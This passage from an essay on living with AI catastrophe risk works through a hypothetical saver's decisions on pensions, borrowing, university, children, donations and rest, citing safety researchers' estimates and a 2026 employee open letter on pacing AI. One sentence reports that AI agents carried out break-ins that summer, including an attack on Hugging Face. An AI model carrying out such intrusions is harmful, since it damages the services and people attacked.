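Suppose her life has two periods of equal length, and she earns money only in the first. Let *q* be the chance that she is alive in the second period, in a world where money is useful. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 dollars a year is then worth as much as going from 40,000 to 80,000. If Ana saves a share *s* of her money, her expected wellbeing is:

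U = ln(1 − s) + q × ln(s)

An extra dollar spent now adds 1/(1 − *s*). An extra dollar spent later adds 1/*s*, but only with probability *q*. She should keep saving until the two are equal, so that 1/(1 − *s*) = *q*/*s*, which gives:

s = q/(1 + q)

Interest doesn't change this answer, because it multiplies her later spending by the same factor whatever she saves.

Few people save half their income. Suppose Ana would put 10% of her pay, or $6,000 a year, into a pension if AI posed no risk. The model gives that result if later spending counts a ninth as much as present spending, perhaps because she expects a short retirement and some other income. The share she saves is then *q*/(9 + *q*).

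| Value of q | Share saved in the simple model | Ana's saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6,000 dollars |
| 0.9 | 47% | 5,450 dollars |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3,160 dollars |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 7 dollars |

A 10% risk makes little difference in the simple model because an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less money. If Ana split 100 dollars evenly between spending and saving, a dollar of savings would be worth 90% as much to her as a dollar of spending. Moving less than three dollars from savings to spending would make the two equally valuable. If she ignored the risk and kept saving half, she would lose only as much wellbeing as she would from losing 0.14% of her money. Ignoring a 50% risk would be as bad for her as losing about 5.5% of it.

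Ana's own saving falls almost in proportion to *q*, so the simple model is slightly too reassuring for someone who saves a tenth of her pay. Her planning range covers only 20 years, but she won't retire for 35. If the annual hazard stays constant until she is 65, her low, middle and high figures give a *q* of about 0.98, 0.83 and 0.30, and she should save about 5,900, 5,100 or 1,900 dollars a year. The middle figure lowers her saving by 900 dollars a year. Only the high figure would change her plans greatly, and it would change them less if she might survive a loss of control with her savings intact.

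### Losing a job, or never needing one

AI could also take Ana's job without killing anyone. Suppose the two periods are now her thirties and her forties, and she expects the same pay in both. If her job is safe, she has no reason to save in her thirties for her forties. Now suppose that, if she is alive and money is still useful in her forties, there is a 20% chance that AI leaves her with no income in that decade.

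| Value of q | Share saved if her job is safe | Share saved with a 20% chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 13% |

The chance of losing her job raises her saving by far more than a 10% risk of catastrophe lowers it. Even at a 50% risk of catastrophe, she saves more than she would with a safe job and no such risk. But ten years without any income is an extreme assumption. If she could fall back on a job at half her current pay, she would save only 8% when *q* is 1 and 3% when *q* is 0.9.

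Elon Musk argues that AI, robots and cheap energy will create such abundance that nobody needs to save for retirement, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Abundance has the same effect in the model as an early death, because savings are useless to Ana either way. If she gives abundance a 20% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance, *q* is 0.7 and she should put about 4,300 dollars a year into her pension.

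She should probably give abundance less weight than that. In Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton business school's pension research centre objects that AI could make the world richer without making everyone richer. People without savings might then be worse off than they are today. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI does the work and the income from it goes to the people who control the AI systems. Each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, which gives people an extra reason to save beforehand. Nobody knows whether control would follow wealth in this way, but Musk's argument holds only if it wouldn't matter.

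### Six safety experts and their pensions

In November 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how likely they thought a catastrophe was and what they were doing about their savings. Mint and the Greek news site imerazante.gr describe their answers. Both note that the six may not be typical of researchers in the field.

| Expert | Estimate | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays as much as he can into his pension |
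| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans for retirement much as he otherwise would |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid nothing in for about ten years |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction within several decades | Saves more |
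| Andreas Kirsch | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without precautions, and extinction is possible | Has changed nothing |

The model best supports Gleave's reasoning. On its own, a 15% risk would lower the share he saves from 50% to 46%. He saves more because he fears AI will destroy jobs, and the second table shows how a modest chance of job loss can affect saving more than the risk of extinction does. He keeps about half his money in broad share indices and also owns shares in chipmakers and other suppliers to AI developers. If AI turns out to be unimportant, he expects to lose money on those shares but to have many years of pay to make up the loss.

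These shares might not protect him as well as he hopes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that rapid growth could raise both companies' future profits and interest rates, and higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. Expectations of extinction would lower share prices too. Gleave could therefore lose his job and much of his portfolio in the same year.

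Yampolskiy argues that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that if he survives he would rather not be poor. That is a good reason to save something, but if *q* were really 0.001, he should save only a thousandth of his money, and he pays in the maximum. His behaviour makes more sense if the risk is spread over time. At a constant hazard, a 99.9% risk over a century leaves a 25% chance of surviving the first 20 years. If he retires after those 20 years, he should save 20% of his money under the simple model, and more if he thinks humanity might change course.

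Mowshowitz's estimate of 70% would give a *q* of at least 0.3 and a share of at least 23%. He explains why he saves more than this in his blog essay *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He would rather call it building up assets than saving for retirement, because money can also be useful long before old age, for example in an emergency when AI is advancing quickly. He adds that people who haven't prepared for an ordinary future feel stressed about it now. The model leaves out both benefits, so its answer is too low for anyone who values them.

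The model doesn't support saving nothing, even at Soares's odds. The recommended saving is 33% with a *q* of 0.5 and 17% with a *q* of 0.2. In *What does it do to your daily life*, on the website for their book, Soares and Yudkowsky write that they would be financially fine if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age. They say that whether they pay into a 401(k), a tax-advantaged American workplace pension account, is therefore "not very informative" about their beliefs.

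Their caveat fits the model, in which someone whose savings already equal everything she will earn in the first period needs to add nothing, even when *q* is 1. Ana doesn't have savings like that, so she can't safely copy them. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. The decade in which he added nothing passed without a catastrophe. If Ana had skipped yearly payments of 6,000 dollars over the same period, she would be missing 60,000 dollars and whatever it would have earned.

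### Loans that nobody would have to repay

Sceptics sometimes ask why people who expect the world to end don't take out large thirty-year loans. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that no bank would lend to someone who said she expected to be dead before the money was due, and that they aren't willing to lie to get a loan.

A borrower who found a willing bank would also gain less than one might expect, because most loans require payments from the first month. On a thirty-year loan of 100,000 dollars at 6% interest, Ana would pay about 600 dollars a month. If everyone died after ten years, she would have paid about 72,000 dollars.

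Mowshowitz asks what someone who borrows until 2033 will do if the world is still there that year. If the borrower means to repay, she has to keep enough money to do so, which means she can't spend much more than before. His one exception is a mortgage, which lets people borrow for a long time at a fixed rate.

The savings model leads to a similar result. If Ana were certain of earning the same pay in her forties, she would borrow about 5% of her income in her thirties at a *q* of 0.9. If there were any chance of having no income in her forties, she would borrow nothing, because without income she couldn't repay the loan and still eat. So people can believe that a catastrophe is likely and still have good reasons not to borrow.

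### What markets and Cold War savers suggest

If millions of people expected to die soon or to become very rich, most of them would want to save less. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savers. Chow and colleagues therefore examine real interest rates (rates after inflation) over several decades for signs of what investors believe about AI.

In a post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong. They define transformative AI that goes well as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Their paper offers evidence that expected growth raises real interest rates, including data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of forecasters covering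 89 countries.

Low rates are better evidence against explosive growth than against extinction. With logarithmic utility, the real interest rate is roughly:

rate = impatience + expected growth in spending + annual hazard

If everyone expected spending to grow by 30% a year, interest rates would rise by almost 30 percentage points. If everyone adopted Ana's middle figure for catastrophe, they would rise by about half a point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move rates. Her high figure would add about 3.4 points. So low rates suggest that investors don't share Irving's or Soares's fears, but they are weak evidence of whether investors put the risk at 1% or 10%.

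The theory also assumes that people who expect a catastrophe save less, but four of Business Insider's six experts don't save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different difficulty, that economic growth can take different forms. If AI produced something entirely new, such as drugs that stop ageing, people might save more to afford it.

Ordinary savers have lived with the fear of extinction before. Mowshowitz repeats a well-known story that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned for nuclear war, didn't pay into their pensions because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect them. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod looked for the same effect in the whole American economy. He measured the perceived threat by how much the press wrote about nuclear war and by the "doomsday clock", the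 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to disaster. He found that people saved much less when the threat seemed greater, though he didn't consider his tests conclusive. Other things that affect saving, such as inflation, also changed during those years.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) avoids that problem by comparing individuals, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing on their existing savings. This was still true after controls for many differences in income, background and psychology. The surveys can't rule out that some other trait made people both more fearful and less likely to save, but the result is what the model predicts.

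The same paper cites Gallup polls from the end of 1983, in which 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. Someone who was 30 at the time and stopped saving would be 73 in 2026. The fear wasn't necessarily unreasonable just because no world war happened, but people who stop saving and then survive have less money in old age.

### Comparing the two mistakes

A student can't leave university by 5%, so the savings model is little help with decisions of that kind. But Ana can still compare what she would lose by being wrong in each direction. Let *A* be what she gives up for nothing if she prepares for a long future and the catastrophe comes first. Let *B* be what she loses if she doesn't prepare and the long future arrives. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe before the preparation pays off, she should prepare when:

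(1 − p) × B > p × A

At a 10% risk, preparing is the better choice unless *A* is more than nine times as large as *B*. At 1%, *A* would have to be more than 99 times as large. At 50%, the better choice is the one that avoids the larger loss.

Being able to change her mind can reduce both losses. If she can repair a mistake, *B* is at most the loss involved in repairing it plus whatever she missed in the meantime. *A* shrinks only if she gets a warning before the catastrophe, since nobody can change course after it. This suggests that when her low and high figures point to different decisions, she should take the option that is easier to undo and put off the irreversible one for as long as waiting does little harm.

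Americans who put money in a pension account can usually reverse the choice. Mowshowitz points out that they can withdraw the money before old age for a 10% penalty plus the income tax they would owe, though some employers' plans restrict withdrawals by current staff. He thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty within a fairly small number of years.

That may be optimistic. Suppose Ana pays 22% income tax and can earn 5% a year in the account, or 4.25% after tax outside it (these rates are invented). If she puts in 1,000 dollars of her pay and takes it out after five years, she gets about 870 dollars. If she had paid the tax first and invested the rest outside the account, she would have 960 dollars. At these rates, the account takes 19 years to catch up. But if her employer added 50 cents for every dollar she paid in, the account would be ahead immediately.

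Locking the money away would cost her about 90 dollars if she needed it after five years. If she left it there until she was 65, she would have about 950 dollars more than in the other account. Extinction hardly affects the choice between the two accounts, because it would make both worthless. Her chance of wanting the money early matters much more, and that depends mostly on her job.

### Leaving university

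Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and has since left because she feared she might not live to graduate. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and doesn't plan to return to MIT.

Suppose a student in her position has two years left. The chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 7% at Ana's high figure and about 13% at Soares's odds of 50% over ten years, so even a student who agrees with Soares should expect to graduate. To think she probably wouldn't, she would need an estimate like that of Marcus Williams, the OpenAI employee who reportedly gave 70% within three years.

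Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate quoted in the same article, has a better argument for leaving university. If AI is going to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year they spend studying leaves them one less year to work. He thought it might take about four years to build artificial general intelligence, and five or six to automate the whole economy. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, said artificial general intelligence was extremely unlikely within five years.

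The date of automation can matter more than the probability of extinction. Suppose Ana could leave work for a two-year degree that would raise her pay by $12,000 a year until she is 65. Ignoring fees and interest, the degree would cost her $120,000 in lost pay.

- With no risk from AI, she would earn the extra money for 33 years, or 396,000 dollars in all.
- At her middle figure, she could expect to earn it for about 30 years.
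- At her high figure, she could expect about 18 years, or 216,000 dollars, so the degree would still be worth taking.
- If AI made the degree useless ten years from now, she would earn the extra money for at most eight years. That is 96,000 dollars, which is less than the degree cost.

The case for finishing a degree is stronger for someone already halfway through, because she gives up less time to get the qualification. It is stronger still if employers won't consider applicants without one. But a good job may be gone in two years, and some people learn more at work, so Blair's choice could turn out well even if AI kills nobody.

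Under the rule about mistakes, a student's decision to leave university depends largely on whether it would take her back. If she can return after a year's leave, she risks little by trying a job. If she would lose her place for good, she should want much better evidence about the next two years than anyone now has.

### Having a child

Krueger has chosen not to have children. Someone who shares his estimate of the risk might want to spare a child an early death, or to keep the time for work. Mowshowitz advises nearly everyone who asks him to have children. He thinks children make their parents' lives and the world better "even if the world then ends", and that having them gives people hope and something to protect. He would hesitate only for the very few people who are unusually well placed to reduce the risk.

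The risk to the child matters as well as the parent's happiness. If Ana had a child at 32 and the annual hazard stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe before the child turned 18 would be 0.9% at her low figure, 9% at the middle one and 46% at the high one.

Mowshowitz says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. Many people would agree, but he is an adult who has already had much of what makes life worth living, and a child who died at three would have had far less. Still, a life of three happy years is very short but not bad. Until a couple of centuries ago, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, and few people think their parents wronged them by having them. But those parents had less choice about having children than Ana does, so their example doesn't show that she should accept the same odds.

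Under the Asymmetry, Ana has a reason not to create a miserable child but no duty to create a happy one. Sudden extinction is therefore a weaker reason against having a child than a future in which people survive but suffer for decades. The range of outcomes she plans for includes both, but decades of suffering are probably only a small part of it.

Some people would go further and say that a parent shouldn't create someone who has a high chance of dying young, however happy the child would be until then. Couples who know they might pass on a fatal disease often decide not to have children for this reason, or use tests to avoid passing it on. Ana can't test for AI risk, but she could wait to see whether the danger passes. The argument is weak at 1%, when the risk is small beside the ordinary uncertainties of having a child, but strong at 46%.

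She could make one of two mistakes. She could have a child before a catastrophe, in which case they would have had some years together, though she might spend some of them afraid for the child. Or she could want a child, not have one and live to be 85, perhaps regretting it for half a century. At her middle estimate of the risk, the second outcome is much more likely, so the risk from AI shouldn't stop her if she wants a child. At her high estimate it might, depending on what she thinks she would owe a child who had an almost even chance of not growing up.

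### What Ana does

Ana's low and middle figures lead to nearly the same decision about her pension, and the chance of losing her job moves her back towards the 6,000 dollars a year she would have saved anyway, so she keeps to that total. For the first few years, she pays into the pension only what her employer will match and puts the rest in savings she can easily withdraw, until she has enough to live on for six months. She can use that money if she loses her job to AI, if she has a child, or if the danger grows and she wants to travel while she can.

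Once she has that reserve, the amount she pays into her pension depends on her estimate of the risk. At 1% or 10%, she would put in most of the 6,000. At 50%, she would put in about 1,900 and keep or spend the rest. By her rule, she can start with the larger payments and reduce them if the evidence points to a higher risk, since she can stop paying in at any time but can't save money she has already spent. She doesn't borrow in the expectation that the world will end before she has to repay, though she would take a fixed-rate mortgage on a flat she wanted to live in.

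She doesn't leave work for the two-year degree either, because she can't tell whether a qualification in statistics will still raise anyone's pay in ten years, and she might not get her job back. The risk of extinction doesn't change this decision, since the degree would pay for itself even at her high figure for that risk. An evening course takes some of her free time, and she can stop after one term.

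Having a child is the only one of these choices that she can never undo, though at some age not having one becomes permanent too. At 30 she can wait two or three years without greatly reducing her chance of conceiving, and in that time she may learn how well developers control much more capable systems. She can't wait for certainty, because researchers may still disagree about the danger when she is 45. She plans to decide by 33, and to have a child then if she wants one and still thinks the chance of catastrophe is closer to 10% than to 50%.

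## Dividing time between risk reduction and present enjoyment

Ana has to decide how many of her 30 free hours a week to spend on reducing the risk, and whether to spend her 40 paid hours on it as well. Her options differ greatly in cost. These are rough yearly figures for her, assuming that she works 50 weeks:

| Option | What it costs Ana in a year |
|---|---|
| Carrying on as before | Nothing |
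| Signing petitions and writing to politicians | A few hours |
| Refusing work that adds to the risk | Nothing now, but perhaps a better-paid job later |
| Giving away a tenth of her pay | 6,000 dollars |
| Volunteering for five hours a week | 250 hours |
| Moving to a safety job at a third of her salary | 40,000 dollars |

### From a petition to a new career

Carrying on as before makes sense for someone who puts the risk near 1%, or whose free time already goes to caring for small children or a sick parent. It is harder to defend for someone who thinks the risk is 10% and watches television most evenings. Hardly anyone is too busy for the quickest political acts, such as signing a petition, though one more signature adds very little to a large total. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people have signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence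 until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely.

Political work can also take up a whole week. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that readers become congressional staffers or join that day's protest at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke to the protesters. He thinks that AI is now a political problem and that only political action will slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

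This work suits people who are good at persuading others and can stand losing most of the time. But it is hard to know what to campaign for. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. If these lawmakers think so, campaigning for one more state law may not be the best use of Ana's evenings.

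Giving money suits people who earn well and whose skills the field doesn't need. If a researcher costs 120,000 dollars a year to employ (an invented figure), Ana's 6,000 dollars pays for about two and a half weeks of research. Volunteering five hours a week adds up to about six full-time weeks a year, but Ana is a beginner, and someone has to find her tasks and check the results. If that takes an experienced researcher an hour a week, and the researcher would have achieved more in that hour than Ana does in five, she is slowing the group down. Volunteering makes most sense as a way to find out whether she is good at the work before she leaves a job for it.

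Ana's money may soon matter less than her time. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and most of Coxon's former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). If one of them gave six million dollars to AI safety, that would equal a thousand years of Ana's gifts. Before she gives to a safety group, she should ask what it would do with another 6,000 dollars. If nobody there has a good answer, she can spend the money on malaria nets instead.

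Changing careers is the most expensive way to help reduce the risk. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, left the tech industry in 2014 to work on AI risk for a third of his previous salary. He and Yudkowsky explain on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he did so because the problem seemed important and few others were working on it. The second reason is weaker now that a few thousand people do such work. The same cut would leave Ana with 20,000 dollars a year, less than she needs to live on. Switching makes sense for someone who would do the job clearly better than the next applicant, would enjoy it, and could live on the pay.

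### A letter that takes a minute to sign

Employees of AI companies have a low-effort option that Ana lacks. On 28 July 2026, a large group of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", whose text appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They warned that AI progress might speed up until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing progress.

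The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It includes 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. A few days later the list had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing, because racing wins the market if its rival slows down and avoids losing it if its rival races, so both race. An employee who asks only her own company to slow down is asking it to fall behind its rivals. If employees everywhere ask for rules that bind all the companies, none of them has to fall behind.

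Signing carried little risk, since the heads of research at several companies and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and 267 people withheld their names. It also committed the signatories to very little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and that they don't agree with one another. Coxon signed in July and resigned six weeks later. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument Ana started from, signed and stayed at Anthropic.

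It is hard to tell what the letter achieved. By December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development and OpenAI had proposed a measure of progress that might help with it, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. That summer's break-ins by AI agents probably contributed more to this than the letter did. After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. Still, even a small contribution to an agreement would be well worth a minute's work.

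### Leaving Anthropic and joining OpenAI's board

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, the safety researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk.

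Christiano is almost as worried as Coxon. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he doesn't claim that these figures are precise or stable. Ana's high figure implies only about 10% over three years. Christiano also thinks that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

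One person could consistently approve of both choices, even though they look like opposites. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so if he was right about the danger, doing it well increased that danger, whereas Christiano's job is to oversee the people who build the models. A junior researcher also has much less power than a board member to slow a company down from inside.

They do seem to disagree about what companies can achieve. Christiano agrees that the risk won't fall far enough without national and international coordination, but he thinks developers can do a lot by themselves, including slowing down and publishing evidence about the dangers. Coxon expects little from developers without political pressure.

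The worry about Christiano's choice is that a respected critic on the board can make a company look safer without making it safer. He says his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. It is fair to judge his own decision the same way. If, after a year or two, nobody outside OpenAI can point to anything it did differently, he will have less reason to stay.

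One weakness of Coxon's decision to leave is that Anthropic can replace him. He had also not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. Leaving cost him money, which made his warning easier to believe. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. He still had shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" while admitting that he liked money. A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations.

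Refusing suits people whose work makes dangerous systems more capable and who can find another job. Others stay because they hope to change things from inside. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said many staff at AI companies desperately want to slow down. For Ana, refusing might mean turning down a well-paid job at an AI company, but it needn't mean giving up her chatbot, since even Coxon advises ordinary users to keep theirs.

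### Guzey's case against a career in risk

The writer Alexey Guzey argues in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk* that careers like Soares's are a mistake. He borrows Patrick MacKenzie's remark that if you want someone to solve a problem, you should make it their project, and if you don't, you should make it their job. Someone who has built a career on a danger will find it hard to believe that the danger has gone away, because they would then lose that career.

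Guzey also believes that paying attention to something, even to oppose it, leads to more of it. His example is Yudkowsky, who, according to Altman, probably did more than anyone to speed up advanced AI, partly by inspiring Altman to start OpenAI. Guzey regrets that frightening thought experiments drew in talented young people who might otherwise have cured diseases.

Safety researchers' incentives are a good reason to be careful with their estimates of the risk, but employees with shares in AI companies have at least as strong a motive to believe that AI is safe. A motive to exaggerate also doesn't make someone's work useless. Firefighters still put out fires, even though they would lose their jobs if fires stopped. The story about Yudkowsky should worry people who publicise how powerful AI could become more than someone who checks the statistics in safety tests. Ana's safety work wouldn't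 take time away from finding cures, because she would otherwise be pricing house insurance.

Guzey makes an exception for an asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years. He thinks working on that would be "amazing" because it is a concrete problem that people would deal with before moving on. Christiano and Coxon believe they are in roughly that position, so Guzey disagrees with them mainly about whether AI resembles the asteroid. Ana can use his advice without settling this. If she takes a safety job, she can treat it as a project with an end date and keep her insurance qualifications up to date. Having another way to earn a living would make it easier for her to notice if the danger passes.

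### Rest as a way to get more done

Whichever option she chooses, Ana will want some time for herself. People who work on urgent problems often justify time off by saying that rest makes them more productive. They could also say that friendship, play and beauty are worth having even when they don't help anyone work. How Ana spends her week will depend on which reason she accepts, because the first justifies only time off that helps her work.

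Some of the evidence about rest and output comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The government suspended its limits on working hours in 1914, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. A year later it set up a committee to study the workers' health and efficiency. One investigator observed 100 women doing fairly heavy work for 60 hours a week and concluded that they could produce just as much in 56. The committee also reported that people who worked seven days a week produced only six days' output.

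In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, the economist John Pencavel (2014) went back to the investigators' data, which covered weeks of 24 to 72.5 hours. Output rose in proportion to hours up to a threshold, and beyond it each extra hour added less. Pencavel (2016) adds in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* that a long week may leave people too little time to recover before the next one. Someone who tries a 70-hour week once might therefore not notice the harm until the following week.

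He had few observations, and he concedes that economists used to thousands may find them almost anecdotal. Nobody can count good research ideas the way factories could count shells, either. Ana probably shouldn't assume she would tire at the same point as a munitions worker. The general pattern is still plausible for research, because tired people make mistakes.

In Pencavel's simple model, weekly output is *E* × *H*, where *H is* the hours someone works in a week and *E* is her output per hour. If *E* falls steadily as *H* rises, weekly output rises more and more slowly and eventually falls. The table uses the invented formula *E* = 1.4 − 0.01*H*.

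| Hours a week | Output per hour | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 48 |
| 70 | 0.7 | 49 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 48 |

A person who cared only about output would still work the last ten hours of a 70-hour week, because those hours add something, even if it is almost nothing. Ana's paid and free time add up to 70 hours, so on these numbers, productivity would give her a reason to sleep and eat but not to see her friends.

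Productivity justifies only as much rest as the work needs. A quiet Sunday, for example, is justified because it improves work in the following days. But if Ana learned that a catastrophe was certain to happen on Friday and that she could do nothing about it, she would have no more useful work to rest for, so productivity would no longer justify time off. Yet most people would think this was when she should be with her friends.

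Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk full time, took what he called a real vacation in November 2026. In *AI #196* he thanked his wife and family and wrote that he didn't know whether he could do the work without them. The week after, he was working seven days a week again and was still behind. The munitions committee would have advised against that schedule. His family may well make him more productive, but presumably he loves them for other reasons.

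### Enjoying things for their own sake

Julia Wise, a longtime member of the effective altruism movement, argued in her 2019 essay *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* that people needn't justify everything they do by how much it improves the world. When she gives to a friend's fundraiser, she does it to support the friend and doesn't have to pretend it is the most effective use of the money, but she should know which goal she is pursuing. By the same reasoning, Ana can choose her AI work by its results and her evenings out by how much she likes the company.

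A blogger called Sarah applies a similar idea to AI. She describes a Fast World, in which AI will transform everything within a few years, and a Slow World, in which it is fine to let a day slip by. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World but not live in it. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to share the hope of a marriage that lasts for decades, which is hard with a countdown running in her head. Much of what she enjoys is ordinary and repetitive, such as coffee in bed on Sundays and the pub on the corner.

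Sarah admits that this is a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. She wouldn't need to if she accepted Ana's middle estimate of a 10% risk over 20 years, which leaves a 90% chance that AI won't cut the marriage short in that time. Divorce is a much bigger threat. Only someone with a far higher estimate would have to ignore her own forecast to believe in her friends' plans.

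People who do have such estimates may find all this self-indulgent. Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic regarded the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. If they are right, an evening in the pub takes time from the work when it matters most, and there will be time for the pub later if humanity survives. For someone in a position to affect the outcome, working very long weeks for a year could be justified. But that schedule needs an end date. Soares has been working on the problem for twelve years, and few friendships would survive such long weeks for that long.

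*Dying with Whimsy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives even odds of doom and expects radical change within one to four years. It advises readers to do whatever useful work they can without burning out, and also to take trips, sing karaoke and wear cat ears. It treats a short future as a reason to have more fun, because there may not be another chance. That reasoning justifies trips and karaoke, but it doesn't justify emptying a pension.

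### Lewis on the atomic bomb

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1948) addressed a similar fear, of the atomic bomb, in *On Living in an Atomic Age*. He told his readers to live as they would have when plague came to London almost every year, or when Vikings might land on any night. Even before anyone invented the bomb, he wrote, they were all going to die, many of them unpleasantly. If the bomb came, they should be working, listening to music, bathing the children or playing darts rather than huddling together thinking about bombs.

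Lewis expected readers to object that the bomb could destroy civilisation as well as individuals. He replied that, according to physics, all life would end anyway, so the bomb could only bring that end forward. A reader commenting on the essay objects that ending thousands or millions of times sooner is an important difference. The reader is surely right, and Lewis partly concedes the point when he says that passengers on a sinking ship would still care if the boiler might blow up now.

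His deeper answer was religious. He thought that nobody can keep taking love or music seriously if nature is all there is, and he treated this as a reason to believe in something beyond nature. A reader who rejects that argument can still accept the practical advice, because the eventual death of the sun doesn't make a song sound any worse now.

Lewis's advice about dread was sound for most of his readers, who could do little about the bomb. It is less complete for people who can help, like those who nursed the sick during a plague. But Lewis lists "working" among the sensible things to be doing, so Ana could follow his advice and still spend her Tuesday evenings on AI safety. She would try not to think about AI for the rest of the week.

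Lewis also thought that survival, even of the species, should never come first and was worth having only by honourable and merciful means. A secular argument is similar. People who want to save the future usually want to because the people living in it will love their friends, make music and bathe their children. If those things make future lives worth saving, they are good in Ana's life too. Someone who valued an evening with friends only as rest would have trouble explaining what extinction would take away.

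This is a good reason for Ana not to see pleasure as a lapse, but it doesn't settle how much she may have, because other people's evenings are worth as much as hers. In the pessimistic version of her earlier estimate, volunteers save one life for every 4,800 hours of work. Someone with 40 years left has about 14,600 evenings, so three hours of Ana's work would give other people about nine evenings in expectation. In the optimistic version, with one life saved for every 48 hours, it would give them more than 900.

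A completely impartial person would work in both cases. If Ana may count her own wellbeing a hundred times as heavily as a stranger's, she can keep the evening for herself under the pessimistic estimate but not under the optimistic one. But losing an evening with her closest friends would hurt far more than losing one spent looking at her phone, so she should give up the phone evenings first.

### Three possible weeks for Ana

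The table sets out three plans, starting on 1 December 2026. The safety job and its salary are invented.

| | No change | Five hours and a gift | Career move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 40 hours at the insurer | 40 hours at the insurer | 40 hours at a safety group |
| Free hours spent on AI | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Free hours left | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Pay per year | 60,000 dollars | 60,000 dollars | 45,000 dollars |
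| Gift per year | 6,000 dollars | 3,000 dollars | None |
| Review date | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2028 |

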